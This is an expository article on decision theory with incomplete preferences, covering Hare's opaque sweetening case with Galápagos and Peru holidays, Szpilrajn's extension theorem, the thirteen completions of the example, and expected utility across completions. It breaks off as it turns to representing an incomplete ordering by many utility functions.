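# Incomplete preferences and acts that rank higher in every completion

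## Preference gaps and a choice between two coin-flip acts

Decision theory studies how an agent's choices should fit its beliefs and values. Its standard form assumes a complete ranking, which means that for any two outcomes, the agent either prefers one or finds them equally desirable. People often have no such ranking. Someone who could become a lawyer or a clarinettist may prefer neither career and still deny that the two are equally desirable. Philosophers call a ranking with such gaps an incomplete preference ordering. They disagree about what it requires of an agent choosing between risky acts, whose results depend on something unknown, such as a coin flip.

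Much of the disagreement concerns one case, which the philosopher Caspar Hare published in 2010. An agent chooses between two acts whose outcomes depend on a coin flip. However the coin lands, the agent has no preference between the two results. Yet if the agent filled the gaps in its preferences in any way that fits the standard theory of risky choice, it would prefer the first act.

### Preferences, indifference and gaps

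A *state* is a way the world might be, such as a coin's landing heads. An *outcome* is what the agent ends up with. An *act* assigns an outcome to each state, a representation that goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage. For example, a one-dollar bet on heads assigns a gain of one dollar to heads and a loss of one dollar to tails.

The basic attitude is *weak preference*. An agent weakly prefers x to y if they consider x at least as desirable as y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) defines the other attitudes in terms of this one. Which of them an agent has toward x and y depends on whether the agent weakly prefers x to y and whether the agent weakly prefers y to x.

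| Weakly prefers x to y? | Weakly prefers y to x? | Attitude |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Strict preference for x |
| No | Yes | Strict preference for y |
| Yes | Yes | Indifference |
| No | No | Preference gap |

"Preference" without an adjective means strict preference from here on. Weak preference is reflexive (everything is at least as desirable as itself) and transitive (if x is at least as desirable as y, and y as z, then x is at least as desirable as z). An ordering is *complete* if the case in the last row of the table never occurs.

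Whether an agent ought to have a complete ordering depends partly on what a preference is. Many economists identify preferences with choices or dispositions to choose, and on that view completeness is automatic, since the agent has to choose something. Most philosophers think of a preference as a judgment that explains the choice, which makes completeness seem like a strong demand. The encyclopedia's example is comparing two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. Many writers hold that rationality constrains the judgments an agent makes but does not require a judgment about every pair.

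### Why a gap is not indifference

In everyday speech, a person with a preference gap might well say "I'm indifferent" or "it's a toss-up". One can distinguish a gap from indifference by slightly improving one of the options and checking whether the person then prefers it.

Wlodek Rabinowicz gives an example with two holidays in "Incommensurability Meets Risk", his chapter in Andersson and Herlitz's *Value Incommensurability* (2022). Let *a* be a trip to the Galápagos Islands and *b* a trip to Peru, both attractive but very different. Let *a+* be the Galápagos trip at a small discount. A traveller who has no preference between *a* and *b* may also have none between *a+* and *b*, despite preferring *a+* to *a*.

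An indifferent traveller could not react like this. Suppose the traveller is indifferent between *a* and *b*. Since *a+* is at least as desirable as *a*, and *a* is at least as desirable as *b*, transitivity makes *a+* at least as desirable as *b*. If *b* were also at least as desirable as *a+*, then *a*, which is at least as desirable as *b*, would be at least as desirable as *a+*. But the traveller strictly prefers *a+* to *a*, so the traveller must strictly prefer *a+* to *b*. An agent who still prefers neither option after one is slightly improved therefore had a preference gap between the original two.

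Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, calls such an attitude insensitive to *mild sweetening*. He observes that this state of mind can be turbulent. In one of his cases, which Rabinowicz retells, someone can save either a Fabergé egg or an album of wedding photographs from a fire. A banknote tucked into the album would make it slightly better to save, but would settle the choice for hardly anyone torn between the two. The stakes can also be trivial. Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* (2014), describe someone who can't choose between bowling and a picnic and then learns that the tram fare to the picnic has gone up by ten cents. The picnic is worse at the higher fare, but the increase doesn't oblige the person to go bowling.

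The reasoning is older than Hare's paper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) finds a hint of it in Savage's 1954 work and a full version in a 1958 paper by R. Duncan Luce, who credited it to Howard Raiffa. In 1986 the legal philosopher Joseph Raz made the corresponding test for values famous with the example of the lawyer and the clarinettist. Some philosophers resist the conclusion about value. They think that one career may be better than the other, or the two may be equal, but that the word "better" is too vague to settle which.

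Gaps also raise a practical worry, which Bales and colleagues set out as a series of trades. An agent who holds *a* and has no preference between *a* and *b* may swap *a* for *b*. The agent then pays ten cents to trade *b* for *b+*, a slightly better version. Having no preference between *b+* and *a*, the agent may swap back to *a*, ending up with the original holding and ten cents less, and can repeat the cycle. Bales and colleagues set the problem aside because agents who make plans and stick to them may be able to avoid the loss. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, are not sure that gaps are rationally permissible, though they note that arguments of this type need more assumptions against gaps than against circular preferences. If gaps are irrational, Hare's case poses no problem for a rational agent, but most writers on the case grant that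 gaps are permissible and ask what follows.

### Four outcomes and two acts

Besides *a* and *a+*, the case needs the outcomes *b*, the trip to Peru, and *b+*, the same trip with a small improvement such as a discount or an extra day in Cuzco. The agent prefers *a+* to *a* and *b+* to *b*, but does not prefer *a+* to *b*, or *b+* to *a*.

These assumptions imply a gap between each version of the Galápagos trip and each version of the Peru trip. If *a* were at least as desirable as *b*, then *a+*, which the agent prefers to *a*, would be preferable to *b*, which the assumptions rule out. If *b* were at least as desirable as *a*, then *b+* would be preferable to *a*, which they also rule out. So neither *a* nor *b* is at least as desirable as the other. Similar reasoning applies to *a+* and *b*, *a* and *b+*, and *a+* and *b+*. The agent's only preferences among the four options are for *a+*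 over *a* and for *b+* over *b*.

Now a fair coin is about to land heads (state S1) or tails (state S2). The agent can perform act X or act Y:

| | S1 (probability ½) | S2 (probability ½) |
|---|---|---|
| X | *a+* | *b+* |
| Y | *b* | *a* |

X leads to a sweetened trip, to the Galápagos on heads and to Peru on tails. Y leads to an unsweetened trip, to Peru on heads and to the Galápagos on tails. The agent cares about the trip and the discount but not about how the coin lands, so the states add nothing to the value of the outcomes. The choice of act does not affect the coin.

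Such a choice could come up at a travel agency, in a version that Anders Herlitz suggested and Rabinowicz reports in a note. The agency sells two holiday packages. X leaves on a Tuesday, and Y leaves on a Wednesday and costs slightly more. The airline will fly to Quito (for the Galápagos) on one of those days and to Lima on the other. It hasn't yet decided which, and both schedules are equally likely. The customer doesn't mind which day the flight leaves.

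In *Hard Choices Made Harder* (2022), Ryan Doody describes the case using two closed boxes. A coin toss that the chooser has not seen determines which box contains a voucher for a skiing holiday and which contains one for a beach holiday. The larger box also contains $20. The chooser knows where the money is but not which holiday is in which box, which is why philosophers now usually call these cases "opaque sweetening".

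### Why Dominance does not settle the choice

The usual advice for risky choices is to maximise expected utility: give each outcome a number for its desirability, multiply it by the outcome's probability, and choose the act with the highest total. This agent can't follow that advice, because *a* and *b* can't both be given utilities. Bales and colleagues point out that there are no incommensurabilities between real numbers, since either one is larger or they are equal. If *a* and *b* had utilities, the agent would therefore have to prefer one trip or be indifferent between them.

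A more modest principle compares acts state by state and needs no numbers.

**Dominance** is the principle that an agent should prefer one act to another if the agent prefers the first act's outcome in every state, and should weakly prefer the first act if the agent weakly prefers its outcome in every state.

Dominance reasoning is sound only if the choice of act does not affect which state comes about. Bales and colleagues illustrate this with an air-raid siren. A fatalist reasons that he will either die in the raid or survive it, and that either way he would rather not have spent the night in an uncomfortable shelter, so he should ignore the siren. He overlooks that sheltering changes his chance of dying. This problem does not arise with the coin, because it lands the same way whichever act the agent chooses.

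Dominance does not apply to X and Y, however. The agent has a preference gap between *a+* and *b* in S1, and another between *b+* and *a* in S2. Both parts of the principle require at least a weak preference in every state, so even one gap would have been enough to keep either act from dominating the other.

The choice is difficult because the agent has preference gaps and the coin pairs *a+* with *b* on heads and *b+* with *a* on tails. An agent who was indifferent between *a* and *b* would have to prefer *a+* to *b* and *b+* to *a*, by the tie-breaking argument above, so X would dominate Y. The choice would also be easy if Y led to *a* on heads and *b* on tails, because X would then be better by one sweetening in each state.

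### Two ways of looking at the choice

One can compare the acts by their chances alone, ignoring how the coin lands. X gives an even chance of *a+* and *b+*, and Y gives an even chance of *a* and *b*. The destinations and their probabilities are the same, but X adds the sweetening. It is hard to see why it should matter that the Galápagos trip comes with heads under X and with tails under Y, when the agent doesn't care about heads or tails. Hare, as Doody reports him, adds that any reason for taking the plain box is equally a reason for taking the other, which also has the $20. On this view the agent ought to choose X. Stochastic Dominance, a general principle that compares acts by their chances of reaching each level of outcome, gives the same answer.

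One can also compare the acts by how the coin lands. If it lands heads, X gives the agent *a+* and Y would have given *b*, and the agent does not prefer *a+* to *b*. If it lands tails, X gives *b+* and Y would have given *a*, and the agent does not prefer *b+* to *a*. So even before the toss, the agent can be certain that they do not prefer what X will in fact bring to what Y would have brought. It seems odd for rationality to require a preference for X that the agent knows will disappear once they see the coin, however it has landed. Bales and colleagues conclude that either act is permissible, as does Miriam Schoenfield in a paper from the same year. Rabinowicz uses the name Complementary Dominance for the corresponding principle about value, that one act is not better than another if it does not have a better outcome in any state.

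Each line of thought is appealing by itself, and with complete preferences they lead to the same conclusion. Hare leaned towards the first, and Francis and Gustafsson have since defended it.

### From rational preference to value

Hare asked whether an agent with these preferences may rationally take Y. Rabinowicz asks whether X is *better* than Y. In his version, each sweetened trip is better than the plain trip to the same place, but neither is better than the plain trip to the other destination. He replaces the preference gap with *incommensurability*, which holds between two items when neither is better and they are not equally good.

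The two questions have the same structure but different subjects. A preference gap belongs to a particular person, who may close it tomorrow by coming to prefer Peru. Incommensurability holds between the trips themselves, and would remain even if that person's preference changed. So an account of what an agent with gaps should choose does not by itself establish which act is better. Rabinowicz connects the two by analysing "better" as, roughly, "what one ought to prefer". He thinks that with most incommensurable items it is permissible to prefer either, a relation he calls parity.

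Rabinowicz also means "better" in a sense that applies before the coin lands. With a fair coin and equal stakes, a bet on heads and a bet on tails are equally good before the toss, even though one will turn out to have been better. Someone who thinks that the value of an act depends only on the state that actually obtains will deny that X is better than Y, since neither state gives X a better outcome. Rabinowicz does not try to refute that view in the chapter. He assumes the standpoint before the toss and asks what the right answer is from there.

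He answers that X is better, and he argues for this partly from the complete orderings that are consistent with an incomplete one. How can one fill the gaps between the Galápagos trips and the Peru trips while keeping the two existing preferences? What does it mean if every such ordering ranks X above Y, even though some put the Galápagos first and others Peru? Does that agreement make X the better act for an agent or a scale of values that still has the gaps?

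## How an incomplete ordering is extended to complete ones

A traveller with no preference between the Galápagos and Peru could form one in many ways. They might put both Peru trips above both Galápagos trips, or decide that the sweetening matters more than the destination and put both sweetened trips above both plain ones. Each way of filling the gaps produces a complete ordering of the four trips, but some complete orderings are excluded because they reverse preferences the traveller already has.

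### What a completion must keep

A *completion* of an incomplete ordering is a complete ordering of the same items, itself reflexive and transitive, that meets two conditions:

- wherever the agent weakly prefers x to y, the completion ranks x at least as high as y;
- wherever the agent strictly prefers x to y, the completion ranks x strictly above y.

Bossert (1999) defines an "ordering extension" this way in *Intersection Quasi-Orderings*, and Nishimura and Ok (2023) define a "completion" the same way in *Best Complete Approximations of Preference Relations*.

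The first condition preserves indifference, since indifference is weak preference in both directions, but it does not preserve strict preference. An ordering in which all four trips tie ranks *a+* at least as high as *a*, as the first condition requires, but it does not rank *a+* strictly higher, as the traveller does. Without the second condition, this all-ties ordering would be a completion of every ordering of the trips.

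A completion can fill a gap with a preference in either direction or with indifference. It can't reverse a preference or turn an existing indifference into a preference. If the traveller decides that claiming the discount is such a nuisance that *a* is preferable to *a+*, they have changed their mind, and the new ordering is not a completion of the old one. A change of mind can also unsettle other preferences, whereas a completion keeps them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes someone who used to prefer mustard A to mustard C and now prefers C to A. If mustard B used to come between them, the new preference doesn't settle where B now belongs, and some of the old preferences involving B may have to be given up.

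Filling a gap also differs from discovering a preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three kinds of incompleteness by how the agent could resolve them. In the first, there is exactly one resolution, because the agent already has a complete ordering and hasn't yet worked out what it is. In the second, there are several, and nothing determines in advance which the agent will reach. In the third, there is none, and the encyclopedia's example is a person who can't say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be preferable to the extinction of the giant panda.

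A preference ordering can also have gaps only because an observer's records are incomplete. Nishimura and Ok point out that researchers who study voting often have data on only some of a voter's comparisons, and so model the voter's preferences as incomplete even if the voter has ranked every candidate.

The mild-sweetening test does not distinguish these cases, because a traveller with an undiscovered preference for Peru might also report no preference both before and after someone offers the Galápagos discount. The definition of a completion doesn't distinguish them either, because an ordering with gaps has completions whether or not the agent could ever come to hold one.

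### Szpilrajn's theorem

Edward Szpilrajn published a proof in *Sur l'extension de l'ordre partiel* (1930) that every ordering without ties has a completion without ties. He mentioned that Stefan Banach, Kazimierz Kuratowski and Alfred Tarski had already found proofs but not published them.

The main step of the proof fills a single gap between two items, x and y, by adding a preference for x over y. The result may not be transitive, so the proof also ranks p above q whenever p is at least as high as x, and y is at least as high as q.

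These additions can't contradict the original ordering. If the step put p above q although q was already at least as high as p, then y was at least as high as q, q at least as high as p, and p at least as high as x. By transitivity y was at least as high as x, so there was no gap between them. Nor can two additions contradict each other. If the step put p above q and also q above p, then y was at least as high as p, and p at least as high as x, so again there was no gap between x and y.

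In the holiday case, suppose one adds a preference for *a* over *b*. Since *a+* is above *a*, transitivity also puts *a+* above *b*. The ordering still does not rank *b+* against either Galápagos trip. Adding a preference for *b+* over *a+* settles both comparisons, and the result, from highest to lowest, is *b+*, *a+*, *a*, *b*. If one instead starts by adding a preference for *a* over *b+*, that single addition completes the ordering, because transitivity then puts *a+* above *b+* and both Galápagos trips above *b*.

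Each step removes at least one gap, so with finitely many items the procedure ends. With infinitely many it may not, and the proof uses Zorn's lemma, which is equivalent to the axiom of choice. The lemma applies to the collection of all tie-free orderings that extend the original one, including those that still have gaps. Pooling all the preferences in any chain of these orderings, each extending the ones before it, gives another ordering in the collection. Zorn's lemma then implies that at least one ordering in the collection has no further extension. That ordering must be complete, because one could extend it by filling any gap it had.

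Proving that every incomplete ordering has a completion requires some form of the axiom of choice. Suppose there are infinitely many finite sets that share no members, and an ordering that ranks none of their members. A completion would select the lowest member of every set, and the ordinary axioms of set theory without choice do not guarantee that such a selection exists. Completing an ordering of the four trips requires no such assumption, because there are finitely many of them. But the domain becomes infinite once the agent compares gambles on those trips at every possible probability.

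Preference orderings usually contain some indifference, so the theorem must also cover ties. The economist Kenneth Arrow stated this more general version, and Bengt Hansson proved it in 1968. Bossert presents a short proof, which follows one by Peter Fishburn. It first groups items into classes, so that the agent is indifferent between all the items in a class. No two classes are tied, so Szpilrajn's theorem gives a complete ordering of them. Each item then takes the rank of its class, which leaves the members of each class tied. *Order Extension and Szpilrajn's Theorem* (Zeller and Stevens 2025) gives a computer-checked version of the general theorem.

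If an agent's preferences form a circle, with one item preferred to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first, no transitive ordering can keep all three preferences. Kotaro Suzumura proved that a set of preferences and indifferences has a completion exactly when it contains no circle with at least one strict preference. The other links in such a circle may be indifferences.

### The thirteen completions of the holiday case

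*Ensemble Prospectism* (Kaivanto, 2016) works through a smaller case with only *a+*, *a* and *b*. The agent prefers *a+* to *a*, so a completion without ties only has to place *b*. There are three such completions, with *b* above both Galápagos trips, between them or below both.

Adding *b+* brings the number of completions without ties to six. Rozen's *Completions for Space of Preferences* gives a general formula for items in separate groups, with no preferences between groups. If the agent has ranked the items within each group, the number of completions without ties is the factorial of the total number of items, divided by the product of the factorials of the group sizes. For two groups of two, this is 4!/(2! × 2!) = 24/4 = 6. There are 24 ways to rank four trips without ties, and a quarter of them put *a+* above *a* and *b+* above *b*.

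| Highest | Second | Third | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a+* | *a* | *b+* | *b* |
| *a+* | *b+* | *a* | *b* |
| *a+* | *b+* | *b* | *a* |
| *b+* | *a+* | *a* | *b* |
| *b+* | *a+* | *b* | *a* |
| *b+* | *b* | *a+* | *a* |

The top row is the *Galápagos-first* ordering, since both Galápagos trips come above both Peru trips. The bottom row is the *Peru-first* ordering.

A completion can also rank a Galápagos trip and a Peru trip equally. Two versions of the same trip can't tie, because the traveller prefers the sweetened one. Three trips can't tie either, because any three include two versions of the same trip. That leaves seven completions with ties. Brackets mark tied trips.

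| Trips that tie | Completions, from highest to lowest |
|---|---|
| *a+* with *b+* | (*a+*, *b+*), *a*, *b* |
| | (*a+*, *b+*), *b*, *a* |
| *a* with *b* | *a+*, *b+*, (*a*, *b*) |
| | *b+*, *a+*, (*a*, *b*) |
| *a+* with *b* | *b+*, (*a+*, *b*), *a* |
| *a* with *b+* | *a+*, (*a*, *b+*), *b* |
| *a+* with *b+*, and *a* with *b* | (*a+*, *b+*), (*a*, *b*) |

No completion has *a+* level with *b* and also *b+* level with *a*, because *a+* would then be above itself. It would be above *a*, which is level with *b+*, and *b+* is above *b*, which is level with *a+*. There are therefore thirteen completions, six without ties and seven with them.

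Rozen also studies how extra information about an agent's preferences shrinks the set of completions. How much it shrinks depends on which options the new preference compares. Of the thirteen completions, five rank *a* above *b*, five rank *b* above *a*, and three make them tie, so a traveller who comes to prefer *a* to *b* still has five completions left. A traveller who comes to prefer *a* to *b+* has only the Galápagos-first ordering left.

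### Recovering the ordering from its completions

The *intersection* of a set of orderings ranks x at least as high as y exactly when every ordering in the set does. Nishimura and Ok give a familiar example from economics, the Pareto ordering of a group, which is the intersection of its members' preferences. If one member of a couple has the Galápagos-first ordering and the other the Peru-first ordering, both prefer *a+* to *a* and *b+* to *b*, but they disagree about every comparison between a Galápagos trip and a Peru trip. The intersection of their orderings therefore has two preferences and four gaps, and is the same as the undecided traveller's ordering.

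Rabinowicz uses the same two orderings in his model of the case. He adds a third, in which the sweetened trips tie with each other and so do the plain trips, and notes that it doesn't change the result. The other ten completions don't change it either, because they all keep the traveller's two preferences and so can't remove anything from the intersection.

The Galápagos-first and Peru-first orderings are both necessary, however. The traveller has a gap between *a+* and *b*, so at least one ordering in the set must rank *b* strictly above *a+*. Only the Peru-first ordering does, because *b+* must then come first and *a* last. For the same reason, only the Galápagos-first ordering ranks *a* above *b+*. Without the Peru-first ordering, the other twelve all rank *a+* at least as high as *b*, so their intersection contains a comparison that the traveller never made.

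Dushnik and Miller (1941), in *Partially Ordered Sets*, define the *dimension* of an ordering as the smallest number of tie-free complete orderings whose intersection is that ordering. The holiday ordering has dimension two, since a single complete ordering has no gaps, but other orderings have a higher dimension. For example, a city might have three museums and sell a ticket to each one and a pass to each pair. A visitor prefers every pass to the two tickets it covers but has no other preferences, so there is a gap between each ticket and the pass for the other two museums. No completion can rank the ticket for museum 1 above the pass for 2 and 3 and also rank the ticket for museum 2 above the pass for 1 and 3. The ranking would then descend from the pass for 1 and 3 to the ticket for 1, the pass for 2 and 3, the ticket for 2, and back to the pass for 1 and 3. The same holds for any two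 of the tickets, so each ticket needs a separate completion that ranks it above the pass that leaves it out. Dushnik and Miller use this pattern to construct an ordering of every dimension. It follows that two completions can agree on a comparison that the original ordering leaves open, even if they agree on little else.

Every reflexive and transitive ordering is the intersection of all its completions, so any ranking that all the completions share is already in the original ordering. Dushnik and Miller proved this for orderings without ties, and David Donaldson and John Weymark proved it in 1998 for orderings that may have ties. Bossert derives the second result from the first by the same method of grouping tied items into classes.

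Szpilrajn's theorem implies that the agent weakly prefers x to y exactly when every completion ranks x at least as high as y. If the agent weakly prefers x to y, every completion ranks x at least as high as y by definition. If the agent does not weakly prefer x to y, then either the agent strictly prefers y, and every completion ranks y above x, or there is a gap between the two. If there is a gap, one can begin the procedure by adding a preference for y over x and then complete the rest, so at least one completion ranks y above x.

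A similar result holds for utility functions. Aryal (2025), in *Coordinate-Free Utility Theory*, considers all the utility functions that give one item at least as high a number as another whenever the agent weakly prefers the first to the second. With finitely many items, if every one of these functions gives x at least as high a number as y, then the agent already weakly prefers x to y.

### How agreement can go beyond the agent's own ordering

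This result is a problem for anyone who wants to use completions to settle the choice between X and Y. If the agent does not rank two acts, some completions rank one higher and some rank the other higher. So if every completion counts, the completions agree only on what the agent already preferred.

If we add X and Y to the four trips, and the agent has no preferences involving either act, there are two groups of two and two groups of one. Rozen's formula gives 6!/(2! × 2! × 1! × 1!) = 180 completions without ties. Swapping X and Y in any of them produces another, so 90 rank X above Y and 90 rank Y above X. Some completions put Y at the top, above even *a+* and *b+*, and X at the bottom. This is absurd as a view about gambles, since Y can lead only to *b* or *a*. But the definition of a completion does not mention states, prizes or probabilities, so X and Y count as two more items, unconnected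 to the trips they lead to.

If an agent's ordering does not rank X against Y, its completions agree that X is above Y only if one excludes every completion that ranks Y at least as high as X. Which completions are excluded matters more than how many. In the holiday case, discarding eleven of the thirteen orderings of the trips can leave the intersection unchanged, while discarding one can change it.

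Dominance, which compares acts state by state, is the least demanding ground for excluding rankings of the acts. Nine of the thirteen completions rank *a+* above *b* and *b+* above *a*, so X has the higher outcome on both heads and tails, and Dominance requires X to rank above Y. In two others, one of these comparisons is a tie, and Dominance requires only that X rank at least as high as Y. Dominance does not apply to the last two, the Galápagos-first and Peru-first orderings, because X has the higher outcome on one side of the coin and Y on the other. X is higher on heads in the Galápagos-first ordering and on tails in the Peru-first ordering. These are also the two completions needed to reproduce the traveller's gaps.

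Independence, a stronger condition, requires that an agent who prefers one gamble to another still prefer it after mixing both with the same chance of the same third gamble. Suppose that only the chances of each trip matter, not which side of the coin leads to it. Since *a+* is above *a*, an even chance of *a+* or *b+* must be above an even chance of *a* or *b+*. Since *b+* is above *b*, that gamble must be above an even chance of *a* or *b*. So X comes above Y in every completion that obeys Independence, including the two that Dominance left open. But neither step compares a Galápagos trip with a Peru trip, so if the agent's incomplete ordering also obeys Independence, it already ranks X above Y without the completions. Someone who thinks there is a gap between X and Y must therefore deny that Independence holds for incomplete orderings, or deny that only the chances matter.

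One can also admit only completions that rank acts by expected utility. Hare uses completions of this kind. Such a completion can't rank X and Y independently of the trips.

Permissibility differs from the other grounds for excluding a completion because it can exclude an ordering of the outcomes as well as an ordering of the acts. Suppose a traveller has never compared the Peru trip with a weekend in a motel beside a motorway. Some completions rank the motel higher, though perhaps nobody with the traveller's tastes could reasonably prefer it. Rabinowicz counts only orderings that it is permissible to hold. He also requires an incomplete ordering that has permissible completions to contain exactly the rankings that all of them share, and he calls this condition well-roundedness.

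Any ground for excluding completions needs support independent of the verdict on X and Y, because anyone can produce agreement by discarding the completions that disagree. Dominance and expected utility have independent support, since decision theorists accept them for agents with complete preferences in choices that do not involve sweetening.

What the agreement among completions establishes depends on whether the gaps are genuine. If the traveller has an undiscovered complete ordering that meets the conditions, that ordering ranks X above Y, because it is one of the completions. If the gaps are genuine, no completion describes what the traveller prefers now. Bales and colleagues can then accept that any traveller with complete preferences should choose X, and still hold that this one may choose Y.

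## Acts with higher expected utility in every completion

Hare's argument for taking X uses only completions that rank acts by expected utility, so an act's rank depends on the trips it can lead to and their probabilities.

### Utilities and the Independence axiom

A *utility function* u assigns a number to each outcome, and an act's *expected utility* is the average of those numbers, weighted by probability. If u(*a*) = 10 and u(*b*) = 0, an act that gives an even chance of each trip has an expected utility of 5.

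Utilities have to represent more than the order of the outcomes. Suppose someone has ranked three holidays and can have either the middle one for certain or an even chance of the best and the worst. If the utilities are 10, 9 and 0, the certain holiday has the higher expected utility, 9 against 5. If they are 10, 1 and 0, the order is the same, but the gamble has the higher expected utility, 5 against 1. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern therefore derived utilities from preferences between gambles. If the best holiday is given a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0, the utility of the middle one is the probability of getting the best, rather than the worst, that makes the gamble exactly as desirable to the agent as the middle one for certain. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as on a temperature scale, and changing them does not affect how expected utility ranks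 acts.

A complete ordering of gambles has a utility function of this kind exactly when it satisfies two further axioms. One is continuity, which roughly rules out infinitely large differences in value. The other concerns mixtures of gambles.

**Independence**: for any gambles P, Q and R, and any probability α between 0 and 1, an agent weakly prefers P to Q if and only if it weakly prefers an α chance of P (and otherwise R) to an α chance of Q (and otherwise R).

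Suppose the agent gets R if a coin lands tails, and whichever of P and Q they chose if it lands heads. The choice matters only if the coin lands heads, and the agent never receives R together with P or Q, so it is hard to see how R could affect which of P and Q is preferable. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, point out that the axiom would be implausible for mixtures of coffee, milk and sugar, whose ingredients affect one another in the cup.

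People still often violate Independence. In the best-known examples, which the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953, many people give extra weight to a prize that is certain.

### What makes a completion coherent

A *coherent completion* of the traveller's preferences is a complete ordering of acts by expected utility, for some utility function u that keeps the preferences the traveller already has. In the holiday case, the only restrictions are that u(*a+*) > u(*a*) and u(*b+*) > u(*b*). These allow thirteen orderings of the trips but infinitely many coherent completions, because all but one of the orderings fit many utility functions that rank some gambles differently. The exception is the ordering in which the two sweetened trips tie and the two plain trips tie. It has only two levels, so its utility functions differ only in their zero and unit and all rank gambles the same way.

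Both inequalities have to be strict, because X and Y would tie if all four trips had the same number. The formal definition in Doody's *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance* requires a completion only to keep weak preferences. In the argument, however, Doody uses only functions that put *a+* above *a* and *b+* above *b*, and Kaivanto's definition explicitly requires this.

Hare uses these completions to define a rule of choice he calls *prospectism*, under which an act is permissible if and only if it has the highest expected utility in at least one completion. The rule gives a definite answer for X and Y because every completion ranks them in the same order.

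### Why the comparison of destinations cancels

For any admissible utility function u,

EU(X) − EU(Y) = ½[u(*a+*) + u(*b+*)] − ½[u(*b*) + u(*a*)] = ½[u(*a+*) − u(*a*)] + ½[u(*b+*) − u(*b*)].

Both differences on the right are positive, so X has the higher expected utility. Neither is a difference between the Galápagos and Peru. Each act gives a one-half chance of each destination, so any advantage of one destination over the other raises both acts' expected utilities equally.

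| Completion | u(*a+*) | u(*a*) | u(*b+*) | u(*b*) | EU(X) | EU(Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galápagos far above Peru | 11 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| Peru far above the Galápagos | 1 | 0 | 11 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| Peru above, Galápagos sweetening worth more | 3 | 0 | 8 | 7 | 5.5 | 3.5 |

The sweetenings need not be equally valuable. In the last row, one is worth 3 and the other 1, and X's expected utility is higher by their average, 2.

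Someone who rejects Independence for the reasons Allais's examples suggest can still accept the verdict on X and Y. In every completion, the better sweetened trip ranks above the better plain one, and the worse sweetened trip ranks above the worse plain one. X therefore offers an even chance of two results, each ranked higher than its counterpart under Y. A theory that gives extra weight to an act's best or worst outcome also ranks X above Y in every completion.

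### Unequal probabilities

The cancellation does depend on the coin's being fair. Let p be the probability of S1, in which X leads to *a+* and Y to *b*. To keep the algebra simple, let both sweetenings be worth the same amount e, and let d be the amount by which Peru exceeds the Galápagos. So u(*a*) = 0, u(*a+*) = e, u(*b*) = d and u(*b+*) = d + e. Then

EU(X) = pe + (1 − p)(d + e) = e + (1 − p)d,

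EU(Y) = pd + (1 − p)0 = pd,

and the difference is e + (1 − 2p)d.

At p = ½ the term with d disappears. At any other probability, one act gives a better chance of Peru and the other a better chance of the Galápagos, so the disputed comparison between the destinations matters. If d can be anything from −D to D, all completions rank X higher exactly when |2p − 1|D is less than e. With e = 1 and D = 10, p must lie between 0.45 and 0.55.

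| Probability of S1 | Lowest EU(X) − EU(Y) | Highest EU(X) − EU(Y) | X higher in every completion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 0.52 | 0.6 | 1.4 | Yes |
| 0.55 | 0 | 2 | No, one tie |
| 0.60 | −1 | 3 | No |
| 1/6 | −5.67 | 7.67 | No |

The size of D depends on how large a sweetening would settle the choice of destination. Suppose the sweetening is a $100 discount, and each further $100 off adds the same value. The traveller would find either trip at $1,000 off at least as desirable as the other at full price, but has no preference at any smaller discount. For this traveller D is ten times e, and the completions still agree if the coin is slightly biased. But if the traveller's only preferences are for *a+* over *a* and *b+* over *b*, d has no upper limit. In some completions the destination then matters a million times more than the discount, and the completions agree only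 if p is exactly one half.

The same formula applies to a traveller who is unsure how fair the coin is. If p could be anything from 0.47 to 0.53, |2p − 1|D is at most 0.6 in the example, and X still has higher expected utility for every combination of probability and utility function. This no longer holds for every combination if p could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6.

### The objection from unequal probabilities

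Hare supports his verdict with a simpler game. A coin toss determines which of two prizes goes into a single closed box, and the agent can take the box alone or the box and a dollar. Obviously the agent should take the dollar. As in the choice between X and Y, one option gives an even chance of each sweetened prize and the other gives an even chance of each plain one. If the chances alone determine what is permissible, the agent should also choose X.

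Bales and colleagues answer that the reason to take the dollar in the simpler game does not depend on equal chances. The dollar improves the prize, whichever prize is in the box, so the agent should still take it if the first prize goes into the box only when a die lands on six and the second goes in otherwise. But if one uses the same die in the two-box game, prospectism no longer requires the agent to take the sweetened box. Bales and colleagues call this a surprising mismatch between the theory and the intuition behind it, since the theory requires X only when the agent's credences are "perfectly balanced".

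In the single-box game, taking the dollar raises expected utility by e whatever the probabilities, because the dollar is always added to the same prize. In the two-box game with the die, p is 1/6 and the difference in expected utility is e + ⅔d, which is negative in any completion where the utility of the Galápagos exceeds that of Peru by more than 1.5e.

But the die also changes what the traveller is choosing between. X now gives a five-in-six chance of Peru, and Y gives a five-in-six chance of the Galápagos. Someone who favoured X because it offered the same chances of the same destinations, plus a sweetening, no longer has that reason, which is what we should expect if the case for X rests on chances. The objection does show that the single-box game gives weaker support than it seems to, because an agent could take the dollar on grounds of dominance without considering the overall chances.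 Rabinowicz's case also has equally probable states, so his conclusion that X is better is compatible with disagreement among the completions at other probabilities.

Perfect balance is required only if the gap between the destinations has no limit, and for most real travellers a large enough discount would decide. Even when it is required, a sudden change at exact equality is normal in expected utility theory. An agent who is indifferent between two options may take either, but must take the first if someone adds a cent to it.

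### Representing an incomplete ordering by many utility functions

So far we have started from preferences between trips and used their completions to rank acts. We can also start from an incomplete ordering of gambles and ask whether a set of utility functions represents it. A set U *represents* an ordering if, for all gambles P and Q, the agent weakly prefers P to Q exactly when P's expected utility is at least as high as Q's for every u in U.

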